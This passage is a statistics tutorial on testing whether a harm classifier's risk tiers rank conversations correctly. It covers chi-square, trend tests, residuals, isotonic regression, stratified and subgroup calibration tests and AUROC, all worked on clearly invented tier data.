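Under the null hypothesis that the tiers make no difference, the expected number of harmful conversations in each invented tier is 4 percent of its size. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E), each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum covers harmless conversations as well as harmful ones, so a table with five tiers has ten cells. Tier 5 has 11 harmful conversations and 39 harmless ones, compared with 2 and 48 expected under the null hypothesis. It adds 9² / 2 + 9² / 48 = 40.5 + 1.7 = 42.2 to the sum.

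| Tier (invented data) | Conversations | Harmful | Expected harmful | Difference | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 16 | −12 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 300 | 6 | 12 | −6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 150 | 12 | 6 | +6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 7 | 4 | +3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 11 | 2 | +9 | 42.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 63.3 |

To turn 63.3 into a p-value, the company needs the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. If it knows the tier sizes, the overall number of harmful conversations and the harmful counts in four tiers, it can work out the remaining counts, so there are 4 degrees of freedom. Under the null hypothesis, chi-square would then average about 4 and exceed 9.5 in 5 percent of samples. The standard formula gives a p-value of about 6 in 10¹³ for 63.3.

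Like a p-value, chi-square does not measure effect size. Doubling every count in the invented table would double chi-square to 126.6 without changing a single harm rate. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

Here N is the number of conversations and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With two columns (harmful and harmless), k is 2 and V is √(63.3 / 1,000), or 0.25. V can range from 0 to 1, but with these invented tier sizes and 40 harmful conversations its maximum is 0.89, which it would reach if all 40 were in tier 5.

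Neither chi-square nor V takes the order of the tiers into account. If the invented classifier's ranking were reversed, with a harm rate of 22 percent in its lowest tier and 1 percent in its highest, chi-square would still be 63.3 and V would still be 0.25. A large chi-square is evidence that harm rates differ between at least some tiers, but not that higher tiers have higher harm rates.

### A test that uses the order

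The Cochran-Armitage trend test gives each tier a numerical score, t, and tests whether harmful conversations are more common in tiers with higher scores. These tier scores are separate from the classifier's risk scores. The simplest choice is 1 to 5.

The test multiplies each tier's surplus or shortfall of harmful conversations by its tier score and adds the results:

T = Σ t × (O − E) = 1 × (−12) + 2 × (−6) + 3 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 9 = 51

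If tiers and harm were unrelated, T would be zero on average. Its variance depends on the overall harm rate, p, the tier sizes, n, and how spread out the tier scores are:

Var(T) = p × (1 − p) × (Σ n × t² − (Σ n × t)² / N)

For the invented data, the variance of T is 0.04 × 0.96 × (5,800 − 2,100² / 1,000) = 0.0384 × 1,390 = 53.4. Dividing T by the square root of its variance gives z = 51 / 7.31 = 6.98. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction are significant at the 5 percent level, and 6.98 has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the tiers were reversed, T would be −51 and z would be −6.98, so the sign of z shows whether the ranking is good or backwards.

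Using the order also makes it easier to detect a weak but steady rise. Another invented sample has 200 conversations in each of five tiers, with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 harmful ones. Chi-square is 5.2 (p = 0.27), while the trend test gives z = 2.28 (p = 0.02). The trend test gives a lower p-value because it tests only for a rise or fall across the tiers, while chi-square accounts for every pattern that chance could produce.

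### Separating the trend from the rest

Squaring z gives the part of chi-square that a straight-line trend accounts for, which is 48.7 in the main invented table. The remaining 14.6, on 3 degrees of freedom, measures how far the harm rates depart from a straight line.

| Part (invented data) | χ² | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 48.7 | 1 | about 3 in 10¹² |
| Departure from a straight line | 14.6 | 3 | about 0.002 |
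| Total | 63.3 | 4 | about 6 in 10¹³ |

The first part supports the claim that harm rates tend to rise with the tiers. The second is evidence against the more specific claim that each step up adds the same number of percentage points. The best-fitting straight line rises by 3.7 points per tier. It predicts a harm rate slightly below zero in tier 1 and about 15 percent in tier 5, where the observed rate is 22 percent.

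A correct ranking can still show a significant departure from a straight line. Harm rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent, for example, rise at every step but by unequal amounts. In the invented table, nearly all of the 14.6 comes from how unevenly the harm rates rise, especially the jump at the top. The fall from 8 to 7 percent between tiers 3 and 4 contributes little, since merging those two tiers would lower the total chi-square by only 0.2.

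### Equal or unequal tier scores

Scoring the tiers from 1 to 5 makes every step between them equally large. The company could instead use the classifier's own risk scores, or double the tier score at each step if it expects harm to be concentrated in the highest-risk tiers. It could also use midranks. A tier's midrank is the average position of its conversations when all 1,000 are ordered by risk.

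| Tier scores (invented data) | z |
|---|---|
| Equal steps: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6.98 |
| The classifier's scores: 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 7.29 |
| Doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 7.53 |
| Midranks: 200.5, 550.5, 775.5, 900.5, 975.5 | 6.13 |

*Armitage's trend test for genome-wide association analysis* explains that the choice of scores affects the test's power (its chance of detecting a real trend) but not its validity. Equally spaced scores can therefore be used even if harm does not rise in equal steps, though the test has the most power when it does.

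The choice of scores can matter more when group sizes are very uneven. *The Assignment of Scores Procedure for Ordinal Categorical Data* reanalyses a study of drinking during pregnancy and birth defects. Scoring each group by the midpoint of its range of drinks per day gave a p-value of 0.01, but midranks gave a very different result. Chuang-Stein and Agresti (1997), in *A Review of Tests for Detecting a Monotone Dose-Response Relationship*, explain that this can happen because neighbouring groups with few people get almost the same midrank, however different they are in practice. Safety data can have the same problem, because the highest tiers are usually the smallest. In the invented table, the midranks of tiers 4 and 5 are only 75 places apart, compared with 350 for tiers 1 and 2.

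Chuang-Stein and Agresti prefer scores that reflect a judgement about the real distances between categories, and consider equally spaced scores a reasonable compromise when there is no obvious choice. They also suggest trying two or three sensible sets of scores. The classifier's own risk scores are a natural choice if its makers meant them as probabilities. If the tiers are only labels such as low, medium and high, equally spaced scores are easier to defend.

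The company has to choose its main set of scores before seeing the outcomes. If it gave each tier a score equal to its observed harm rate, z² would equal the whole of chi-square. Comparing that z with the usual 1.96 would produce a "significant" trend about 43 percent of the time in a large sample with five tiers unrelated to harm.

Order-restricted tests do not require scores for the tiers. They assume that harm rates never fall from one tier to the next, pool any neighbouring tiers that break this order, and compare the result with a null distribution that allows for the pooling. According to Chuang-Stein and Agresti, preliminary studies suggest that these tests have more power when all the groups above the lowest are about equally affected, and less when the rise is closer to a straight line. They would therefore suit a classifier whose upper four tiers are all equally risky.

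### Graded outcomes

If reviewers grade conversations as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, rather than just harmless or harmful, the company can use the Jonckheere-Terpstra test. It compares every pair of conversations from different tiers and counts how often the one from the higher tier has the worse outcome, with ties counting as half. It then checks whether the total is higher than chance would produce. The test needs no numerical scores for tiers or outcomes.

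Chuang-Stein and Agresti analyze a trial in which 802 trauma patients received a placebo or one of three doses of a drug, and doctors graded their outcomes on a five-level scale from death to good recovery. The Jonckheere-Terpstra test gave z = 3.10. A trend test with equally spaced scores for both dose and outcome gave the same value, while other outcome scores gave values from 2.35 to 3.59.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the Jonckheere-Terpstra test is equivalent to the trend test with midranks, so it would give 6.13 for the invented table. It adds information only when the outcome has more than two grades, and even then it may add little when harm is rare. Grading the 40 harmful conversations in the invented table would add 780 pairs of harmful conversations to compare, but the result would still depend mostly on the 38,400 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation.

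A company that cares mainly about severe harm has two better options. It can run the test on the harmful conversations alone, to see whether the worst ones are in the higher tiers. Or it can score the outcomes, such as 0 for harmless, 1 for mild and 10 for severe, and test the correlation between those scores and the tier scores. This gives severe cases more weight, but the company has to justify scoring severe harm ten times as high as mild harm.

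### Exact and permutation tests for small counts

The usual chi-square p-value is an approximation that works well when expected counts are large. A common rule of thumb is that most cells should have an expected count of at least 5. In the invented table, tier 4 has 4 expected harmful conversations and tier 5 has 2.

A permutation test avoids the approximation. It keeps the tier sizes and the total of 40 harmful conversations, shuffles the labels among all 1,000 conversations, and recalculates the statistic. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share in which the statistic was at least as large as the value from the original data. Fisher's exact test does the same for a table with two rows and two columns, but it calculates the probability of every possible table instead of shuffling.

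The standard chi-square formula and a test that shuffles the labels can give very different p-values. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) analysed 1,250 prompts and responses that people at Microsoft had labelled. One of their tables compares the severity of the responses, on four levels, with their relevance, on three. Chi-square was 50.2, for which the standard formula gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The researchers instead shuffled the labels 50,000 times and got a p-value of 0.0003.

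The reason is a nearly empty cell. Only 7 responses had the highest severity and only 29 had the lowest relevance, so the expected number of responses with both was 0.16. Between three and four times in 10,000, a shuffle puts three responses in that cell, which adds about 50 to chi-square. The association was still significant, but it was weak (Cramér's V = 0.14).

For the invented tiers, the exact p-value for chi-square is about 1 in 10⁸, more than 10,000 times larger than the 6 in 10¹³ from the standard formula. The correction makes no practical difference here, but it could change the conclusion for a borderline result. The gap between the two values is also a reason not to take very small p-values literally. A test with 50,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below about 0.00002.

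The trend test depends less on large counts because it has only one degree of freedom. Chuang-Stein and Agresti note that the approximation tends to become accurate sooner, as counts grow, for statistics with fewer degrees of freedom. But Brownstein and Cai (2019), in *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates*, cite evidence that the test can find false trends too often when group sizes are very different, even in large samples. The invented tiers range from 50 to 400 conversations. Shuffling the labels and recalculating T each time accounts for these uneven sizes, because every shuffle preserves them.

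Fisher's test is useful for comparing the two ends of the scale. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tested for a trend in false positives across five generations of Anthropic's models, then used Fisher's test to compare the first generation with the last. It reports both tests twice, once counting the 24 runs per generation and once counting 96 individual errors. Reporting both is sensible because errors in the same run may not be independent, in which case the larger count would overstate the evidence. Shuffling the labels does not solve this problem, because it moves each label separately even when one user wrote several of the conversations.

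### What a trend test can miss

A significant trend does not prove that the harm rate rises at every step. In the invented table it falls between tiers 3 and 4 although z is 6.98. Fisher's test gives these results for the separate steps:

| Step (invented data) | Harm rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 to 2 | 1% to 2% | 0.34 |
| Tier 2 to 3 | 2% to 8% | 0.004 |
| Tier 3 to 4 | 8% to 7% | 0.81 |
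| Tier 4 to 5 | 7% to 22% | 0.014 |

Chuang-Stein and Agresti suggest dividing the 5 percent significance level by the number of steps when comparing neighbouring groups, which gives 0.0125 here. By that standard, only the rise from tier 2 to tier 3 is significant. The overall trend is far clearer than any single step because it draws on all 1,000 conversations and the large differences between distant tiers.

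Real data contain similar cases. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, gave language models increasing amounts of extra training and measured how often they behaved harmfully. In one series the harm rates were 3.8, 26.2 and 21.7 percent. The trend was highly significant (z = 5.20) although the rate fell at the last step. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, measured how often language models make a certain formatting error and found significant trends even in some models whose error rates fell and then rose.

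Order-restricted tests assume a rising order, but they can also give a significant result when the observed values don't rise at every step. Chuang-Stein and Agresti give a hypothetical trial in which average improvement was 2.72 on placebo, 2.62 on a low dose and 3.05 on a high dose. An order-restricted test gave a p-value just under 0.05, because the high-dose result was unusual enough to outweigh the small drop from placebo to low dose.

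Some reversals are only noise. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) found that patients' risk rose with their score in every data set except one, where patients scoring 0 had a slightly higher rate than those scoring 1. Far fewer patients scored 0 than any other value, and the paper attributes the reversal to chance. A classifier is also most likely to confuse neighbouring tiers. The largest guard that Wang and colleagues tested put 71.5 percent of cases at the correct level out of five, and 96.6 percent within one level of it.

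A non-significant trend is just as easy to misread, because the sample may be too small to detect a real one. As an invented example, suppose a classifier's true harm rates in five equally sized tiers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent. The ranking is correct, but a trend test would detect the trend only about 63 percent of the time with 1,000 conversations and about 36 percent of the time with 500.

The harm rates may also rise and then fall, so that the two movements partly cancel out. In another of Del Pinal and colleagues' series, the rates were 3.8, 9.6 and 6.2 percent, and the rise was significant but the overall trend was not. More data might eventually make such a trend significant without making it a better description of the rates, so the company should look at the rates themselves before concluding that it needs more labels.

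When a trend test is not significant, a confidence interval for the slope shows which trends are still compatible with the data. In another invented example, the company labels 100 conversations in each of five tiers and finds 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6 harmful ones, from the bottom tier to the top. The trend test gives z = 1.13 and a p-value of 0.26. The estimated slope is 0.7 percentage points per tier, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 1.9. The classifier's ranking could therefore be unrelated to harm rates, or its top tier could have a harm rate nearly 8 points above its bottom tier.

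## Finding the tiers and groups that break the pattern

The chi-square of 63.3 for the invented sample doesn't show which tiers differ from the rest, and researchers often don't run the further analysis needed to find out. Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, looked at 13 psychology articles containing 121 chi-square tests. In 34 of the tests, a significant result could have come from more than one place in the table, and in almost all of those the researchers did no further analysis.

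A few researchers picked out a cell by eye, which can mislead. One study compared how 553 patients paid for treatment under three models of care. It highlighted the commercially insured patients in the smallest group, who made up 60.6 percent of that group, the highest percentage in the table. But the group had only 33 patients. Twenty had commercial insurance, against 14.8 expected by chance, a gap that Sharpe calculates as 1.9 standard errors. Five other cells had gaps of more than 2 standard errors.

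### Raw, Pearson and adjusted residuals

A raw residual is the observed count minus the expected count, O − E. For harmful conversations, it was −12 in tier 1 and +9 in tier 5. Raw residuals are hard to compare because a cell with a large expected count varies more by chance. Tier 1's residual is larger in size, but a count 12 below an expected 16 is less surprising than a count 9 above an expected 2.

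The Pearson residual allows for this by dividing by the square root of the expected count:

Pearson residual = (O − E) / √E

Squaring the Pearson residuals and adding them over all the cells gives chi-square. The adjusted residual has two more factors in the denominator:

Adjusted residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − n/N) × (1 − h/N))

n is the number of conversations in the tier, h is the total number of harmful conversations, and N is the number of conversations in the table. For tier 5, the adjusted residual is 9 / √(2 × 0.95 × 0.96) = 9 / 1.35, or 6.66.

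Only the adjusted residual can be read as a z-score, which has a standard deviation of 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The raw gap has a standard deviation smaller than √E because the expected count comes from the same data as the observed count. If one more conversation in tier 1 were harmful, the overall harm rate would rise, and tier 1's expected count would rise with it. *Exact Moments of Residuals of Independence* (2024) derives the exact variance of the raw residual under the null hypothesis. This variance contains the same two factors and a correction of (N − 1)/N, which would only change tier 5's residual from 6.66 to 6.67.

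The factors make a large difference in Tier 1, which has 12 fewer harmful conversations than expected and therefore 12 more harmless ones. The Pearson residual is −3.00 for the harmful cell but only +0.61 for the harmless one. Anyone who read 0.61 as a z-score would wrongly conclude that the number of harmless conversations was unremarkable. The adjusted residuals are −3.95 and +3.95, equal in size because both cells reflect the same deviation.

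Not all textbooks make this distinction. LibreTexts' *Examining residuals for the source of differences* describes Pearson residuals as scaled much like a standard normal distribution and recommends focusing on values over 2. Huang, in *Residuals for Logit Models*, points out that their variance is below 1, so this cutoff misses some real departures. Agresti, a statistician known for work on categorical data, also argues for the adjusted residual over the more popular Pearson residual.

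The names also vary between sources. Sharpe and LibreTexts call the Pearson residual "standardized", while Agresti uses that word for the adjusted residual. The statistics program SPSS prints both, labeling the Pearson residual "standardized" and the other "adjusted". The safest way to tell them apart is to check a table with two columns, where the two adjusted residuals in each row must be equal in size and opposite in sign.

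### What the residuals say about each tier

| Tier (invented data) | Harmful | Expected | Pearson residual | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | −3.00 | −3.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | −1.73 | −2.11 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 2.45 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 6.36 | 6.66 |

An adjusted residual beyond about 2 suggests a real departure in a table with few cells, and one beyond about 3 does so in a table with many. Sharpe cites this rule of thumb from Agresti, who drew on a 1973 paper by Shelby Haberman. Testing several residuals at once calls for stricter cut-offs. In *Analysis of residuals in contingency tables*, García Pérez, Núñez Antón and Alcalá Quintana (2015) found that examining residuals only after a significant chi-square can still produce up to six times the intended rate of false findings.

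With only two outcomes, a tier's adjusted residual is the z-score for comparing that tier with all the others combined. Tier 1's harm rate is 1 percent, against 6 percent in the rest of the sample, and its residual of −3.95 is clear evidence that it is safer. Tier 2's rate is 2 percent, against 4.9 percent elsewhere, but the evidence is weaker because its residual of −2.11 only just passes the looser cut-off. Tier 3 has twice as many harmful conversations as expected, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

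Tier 4 has a clearly higher harm rate than tiers 1 and 2 combined, with 7 harmful conversations out of 100 compared with 10 out of 700 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.003). Its residual of 1.61 is below 2, but this doesn't show that its risk is average, because the residual's comparison group includes tier 5, which raises the group's harm rate.

Tier 5 has by far the largest residual, 6.66, although the exact size means little because the expected count is only 2. The normal curve gives a probability of about 3 in 10¹¹ for a residual this far from zero, while an exact calculation gives about 1 in a million. Both probabilities are small enough to conclude that tier 5 is riskier than the rest.

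Tier 5 also accounts for 42.2 of the total chi-square of 63.3, so two thirds of the evidence against the null hypothesis comes from 5 percent of the conversations. A classifier that recognised only the most blatant cases and scored everything else at random could also produce a large chi-square.

To check for this, the company can drop tier 5 and retest the other four tiers. Chi-square falls to 24.5 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.00002), and the trend test gives z = 4.44. So in the invented data, the classifier also separates the lower tiers from one another, though it mainly separates tiers 1 and 2 from tiers 3 and 4.

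### Is tier 4 really safer than tier 3?

Tier 3 has 12 harmful conversations out of 150 and tier 4 has 7 out of 100, a combined harm rate of 7.6 percent. If both tiers had that rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.076 × 0.924 × (1/150 + 1/100)) = 0.034

The observed difference is 0.01, which gives a z of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.77, close to the 0.81 from Fisher's test. Because the company chose this comparison after noticing the reversal, it would need a larger z than the usual 1.96 under Sharpe's guide. For a table with 4 degrees of freedom, the most cautious cut-off is the square root of 9.49, or 3.08. The observed z is well below both cut-offs.

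These data therefore don't establish whether tier 4 is safer than the other tier, equally risky or riskier. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from tier 4 being 7.6 percentage points safer to its being 5.6 points riskier. Even if the true harm rates were 12 percent in tier 4 and 8 percent in the other tier, consistent with the classifier's ranking, about one in seven samples of this size would show a lower rate in tier 4.

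More labels would help if the true difference is large. The company would need about 880 labels per tier for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 12 percent. Detecting a fall from 8 to 7 percent with the same chance would take about 11,000 per tier, and a difference of one conversation in a hundred probably wouldn't change what the company does.

### Pooling tiers that are out of order

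Isotonic regression, like the order-restricted tests, assumes that harm rates never fall from one tier to the next. Its estimates are the rates that satisfy this assumption with the smallest total squared distance from the observed rates, weighting each tier by its size.

The usual way to calculate it is to pool adjacent violators. The analyst starts at the bottom tier and moves up. Whenever a tier has a lower rate than the one below it, the analyst merges the two and gives both their combined rate. If the merged rate is lower than the rate of the next tier down, the analyst merges that tier too. In the invented table, tiers 3 and 4 are the only violators, and both get the combined rate of 7.6 percent.

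Merging two tiers can require merging the tier before them too. Suppose four tiers of equal size have harm rates of 1, 5, 6 and 2 percent. Merging the last two gives 4 percent, which is lower than the second tier's 5 percent, so the last three tiers merge at 4.3 percent.

The fitted rates are useful for planning. If the company wants to predict what share of tier 4 conversations its reviewers will find harmful, 7.6 percent is probably a better guess than 7 percent, because it is based on 250 conversations instead of 100. This holds only if the classifier ranks the tiers correctly, or at least doesn't get them backwards.

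Isotonic regression cannot produce fitted rates that fall as the risk tier rises, so the fitted rates are not evidence that the ranking works. If five equally large tiers were unrelated to harm, the fitted rates would still rise somewhere about 80 percent of the time in large samples. Otherwise, the method would merge all five tiers into one. Any report of the fitted rates should therefore show the observed rates next to them.

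Two tiers can share an estimate without being merged. The company could reasonably merge tiers 3 and 4 permanently if it treats them the same way and a new batch of labels again shows little difference between them. If they lead to different actions, such as a warning in one and human review in the other, it should keep them separate until it has enough labels to tell whether the distinction is worth making. It should also keep them separate if they contain different kinds of harm, even if their harm rates are equal. For example, tier 3 might be mostly insults and tier 4 mostly requests for weapons.

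### How mixing groups can create a ranking

The residuals so far compare tiers across all the traffic. But the traffic may contain groups with very different harm rates, and a classifier can appear to detect harm when it only gives higher scores to a group with a higher harm rate.

Suppose a chatbot serves speakers of two languages, and the classifier sorts 1,000 labelled conversations in each language into a low tier and a high tier. All the numbers are invented.

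| Group (invented data) | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 18 of 900 harmful (2%) | 2 of 100 harmful (2%) |
| Language B | 10 of 100 harmful (10%) | 90 of 900 harmful (10%) |
| Both together | 28 of 1,000 harmful (2.8%) | 92 of 1,000 harmful (9.2%) |

Within each language, the tier makes no difference to the harm rate. When the company combines the languages, the high tier's harm rate is more than three times the low tier's (z = 6.0). This is because the classifier puts most language B conversations in the high tier, and language B has a higher harm rate.

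The combined rates are accurate, and flagging the high tier would catch 92 of the 120 harmful conversations. However, flagging every conversation in language B would catch 100 of them with the same number of flags, so the score adds nothing to what the company could learn by checking the language. Flagging the high tier would also burden people using language B far more, because it would flag 90 percent of harmless conversations in language B and 10 percent of those in language A.

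Mixing groups can also make a good ranking look backwards, which is what "Simpson's paradox" usually means. In the next invented example, the harm rate doubles from the low tier to the high tier in both languages.

| Group (invented data) | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Language C | 1 of 100 harmful (1%) | 18 of 900 harmful (2%) |
| Language D | 90 of 900 harmful (10%) | 20 of 100 harmful (20%) |
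| Both together | 91 of 1,000 harmful (9.1%) | 38 of 1,000 harmful (3.8%) |

Here the classifier gives high scores to the safer language. In the combined table, the high tier appears less than half as risky as the low tier, even though the classifier ranks conversations correctly within each language.

### Testing the ranking within groups

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares tiers only within groups and then combines the results. For each language, the company calculates how many harmful conversations it would expect in the high tier if harm and tier were unrelated in that language. It then adds the gaps between observed and expected counts and divides by their combined standard error:

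z = Σ (O − E) / √(Σ V)

The variance for each language is V = h × (N − h) × m × (N − m) / (N² × (N − 1)), where N is the number of conversations in that language, h is how many are harmful and m is how many are in the high tier.

In language A, 10 percent of conversations are in the high tier, so the company would expect 2 of the 20 harmful ones to be in that tier, and 2 are. In language B, it would expect 90 of the 100, and 90 are. Both gaps are zero, so z is also zero and the apparent ranking disappears.

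In the high tier, language C has 18 harmful conversations against 17.1 expected, and language D has 20 against 11. The gaps add up to 9.9 and the variances to 10.5, so z is 9.9 / √10.5, or 3.06 (p = 0.002). When conversations are compared within each language, the high tier has more harm than expected, whereas the combined table had reversed the ranking.

With more than two tiers, the company can do the same with the trend test. It calculates T and its variance separately in each language, adds up the T values, and divides the total by the square root of the summed variances. The result then measures only how well the classifier orders conversations within each language.

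Because the test adds up the gaps, gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If a classifier ranked conversations correctly in one language and backwards in another, z could be close to zero, as it would be if the score were worthless in both. The company should therefore also look at the harm rates in each language. When harm is rare, however, splitting traffic by language, country and product at once would leave many groups with no harmful conversations, and those groups add nothing to the test.

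### Searching for groups nobody thought of

A stratified test covers only the groups a company has thought to define. The classifier might fail on a combination of traits, such as long conversations about medicine in one language, and there are too many combinations to test one by one. In *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) developed a test for whether any such group exists. The test checks calibration rather than ranking, so it treats the score as a probability and looks for groups whose true harm rate differs from that probability by more than a chosen tolerance.

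The residual here belongs to a single case. It is the outcome, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, minus the predicted probability. A harmful conversation with a score of 0.05 has a residual of 0.95, and a harmless one with the same score has a residual of −0.05. One residual says little, but if 15 of 100 conversations scored 0.05 turn out harmful, their average residual is 0.10, and the classifier is underestimating their risk. (These numbers are invented.)

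The simplest version of the test looks for underestimated risk in four steps:

1. Split the labelled cases into two parts. On the first part, train several models to predict the residual from what is known about each case, including its score.
2. Use these models to sort the cases in the second part, putting those with the largest predicted residuals first.
3. Go down the list and keep a running total. Each case adds its outcome minus the score and the tolerance, multiplied by its predicted residual. If the models have found a group whose risk the classifier really underestimates, the total climbs while the list passes through that group and then levels off or falls.
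4. Compare the highest point of the running total with what chance would produce. To do this, simulate new outcomes many times as if every case's true risk were its score plus the tolerance, the worst miscalibration that the null hypothesis allows.

Keeping the two parts separate is essential because a flexible model can always find a group with bad residuals in the data used to train it, but a group that exists only by chance should not reappear in new data. Feng and colleagues also developed a cross-validated version, which rotates every case through the test part. This uses the labels more efficiently, but its guarantee against false findings applies only in large samples. In a simulation, the error rate stayed under control even with 100 cases.

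An early peak in the running total suggests that the scores are wrong for a small group, while a steady climb suggests that they are wrong almost everywhere. To find out what defines the group, the researchers shuffled one variable at a time and measured how far the peak dropped.

They compared their test with five others on simulated data with ten variables, and theirs was the most likely to detect miscalibration in every setting. Tests that grouped cases only by predicted risk did worst, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel out within the same risk level. Some rival tests also modelled the residuals but then sorted cases into bins, and these had as little as half the power of tests that used a running or overall total. But the miscalibrated groups made up 30 to 80 percent of cases, so the results are weaker evidence about a failure that affects one conversation in a hundred.

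In the simulations, when the model under audit was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, other random forests were poor at finding its errors. Kernel logistic regression, a different type of model, usually did better. The audited forest had already extracted most of the patterns that random forests can find. For the first step, a company that audits a guard built on a language model may likewise need to search the guard's residuals with something other than a similar language model.

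Feng and colleagues then audited two models trained on real data, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. One predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. They found that it overestimated the risk, apparently for a small group. The most informative variable after the predicted risk was how often the patient had contact with the hospital.

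The other model, a neural network that predicted whether online comments were toxic, is closer to a safety classifier. It was trained on 8,000 comments from the public CivilComments data set and audited on 2,000 to 6,000 others. The test showed that it underestimated toxicity. The running total climbed steadily, so the problem was widespread rather than confined to one group. The predicted risk was again the most informative variable, followed by whether the comment related to Black identities.

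This does not show whether the classifier or the labels were wrong about those comments. If the labellers were too quick to call comments about Black people toxic, an accurate classifier would appear to underestimate their toxicity. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that fails to match the data from data that fail to match the desired state of the world, and their test can detect only the first problem.

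The invented company already knows that its raw scores are too high in every tier, so it would gain little by running this test on them. It could instead replace each score with the tier's harm rate in an earlier batch of labels and look for groups in which those rates are wrong. In the example with languages A and B, the predictions would be 2.8 percent for the low tier and 9.2 percent for the high tier. The harm rate would be 7.2 percentage points above the prediction in language B's low tier and 7.2 points below it in language A's high tier. If language were among the recorded variables, a model of the residuals could find both groups even if no one had suspected that language mattered.

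The tolerance determines whether the test would detect them. Language B's low tier has 10 harmful conversations out of 100. With no tolerance, the null hypothesis predicts 2.8, so 10 is far too many to be chance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the expected number can be as high as 7.8, so 10 could easily be chance. A tolerance that suits toxic comments can be too loose for rare harms, because it would pass a group with a predicted harm rate of 1 percent and a true rate of 6 percent. But with no tolerance, a large enough audit would reject almost any classifier over trivial errors. The company should set the tolerance at the smallest gap that would change how it treats a group.

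## Measuring how well the ranking separates harmful cases

AUROC measures how well the classifier separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The chi-square and trend tests don't measure this, although they gave strong evidence that harm is related to tier in the invented sample. A company can calculate AUROC by hand from its table of tiers.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

The invented sample has 40 harmful and 960 harmless conversations, which make 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful conversation is in the higher tier, and as 0.5 if both are in the same tier. For example, each of the 11 harmful conversations in tier 5 is above the 921 harmless ones in tiers 1 to 4 and tied with the 39 in tier 5. That gives 921 + (39 × 0.5) = 940.5 for each, or 10,345.5 for all 11.

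| Tier (invented data) | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless in lower tiers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 396 | 0 | 792 |
| 2 | 6 | 294 | 396 | 3,258 |
| 3 | 12 | 138 | 690 | 9,108 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 828 | 6,121.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 39 | 921 | 10,345.5 |
| All | 40 | 960 | | 29,625 |

AUROC is 29,625 / 38,400, or 0.771. The numerator is also the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. If tiers and harm were unrelated, U would average 19,200, half the number of pairs. The test gives a z of about 6.13, the same as the trend test with midranks.

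Somers' D uses the same pairs. It is the number ranked correctly minus the number ranked the wrong way round, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. In the invented sample, 26,583 pairs are in the right order, 5,733 are in the wrong order and 6,084 are tied, so D is 20,850 / 38,400, or 0.54. D always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it is 0 for a score that ranks no better than chance and −1 for one that ranks every pair the wrong way round.

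Ties matter for classifiers with few distinct scores. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to handle them: put the harmful cases first, put the harmless cases first, or average the two results. Software that plots these curves normally uses one of the last two. For the invented classifier, the three methods give AUROCs of 0.85, 0.69 and 0.77, respectively. The spread could be even wider for a guard that outputs only three labels.

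### How precise is 0.771?

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that needs only the AUROC, A, the number of harmful cases, m, and the number of harmless cases, n:

SE² = (A × (1 − A) + (m − 1) × (Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1) × (Q₂ − A²)) / (m × n)

Q₁ is the chance that two random harmful cases both outrank the same harmless one, and Q₂ is the chance that one harmful case outranks two random harmless ones. The formula includes them because the pairs overlap. A single harmful conversation in tier 1 affects 960 pairs, so the 38,400 pairs carry far less information than 38,400 independent comparisons. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A / (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² / (1 + A). For the invented sample, these approximations give 0.628 and 0.672, the standard error is 0.044, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.685 to 0.858.

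The two approximations assume that the scores follow a particular type of distribution. DeLong's method, from 1988, uses the observed scores instead:

1. For each harmful conversation, find the share of harmless ones that it outranks, counting ties as half. In the invented data, this is 0.21 in tier 1 and 0.98 in tier 5.
2. For each harmless conversation, find the share of harmful ones that outrank it. This is 0.95 in tier 1 and 0.14 in tier 5.
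3. Calculate the variance of each set of shares, divide it by the number of conversations in the set, and add the two results.

For the invented sample, this gives 0.0551 / 40 + 0.0508 / 960 = 0.00143. The standard error is the square root, 0.038, and the interval is 0.697 to 0.846.

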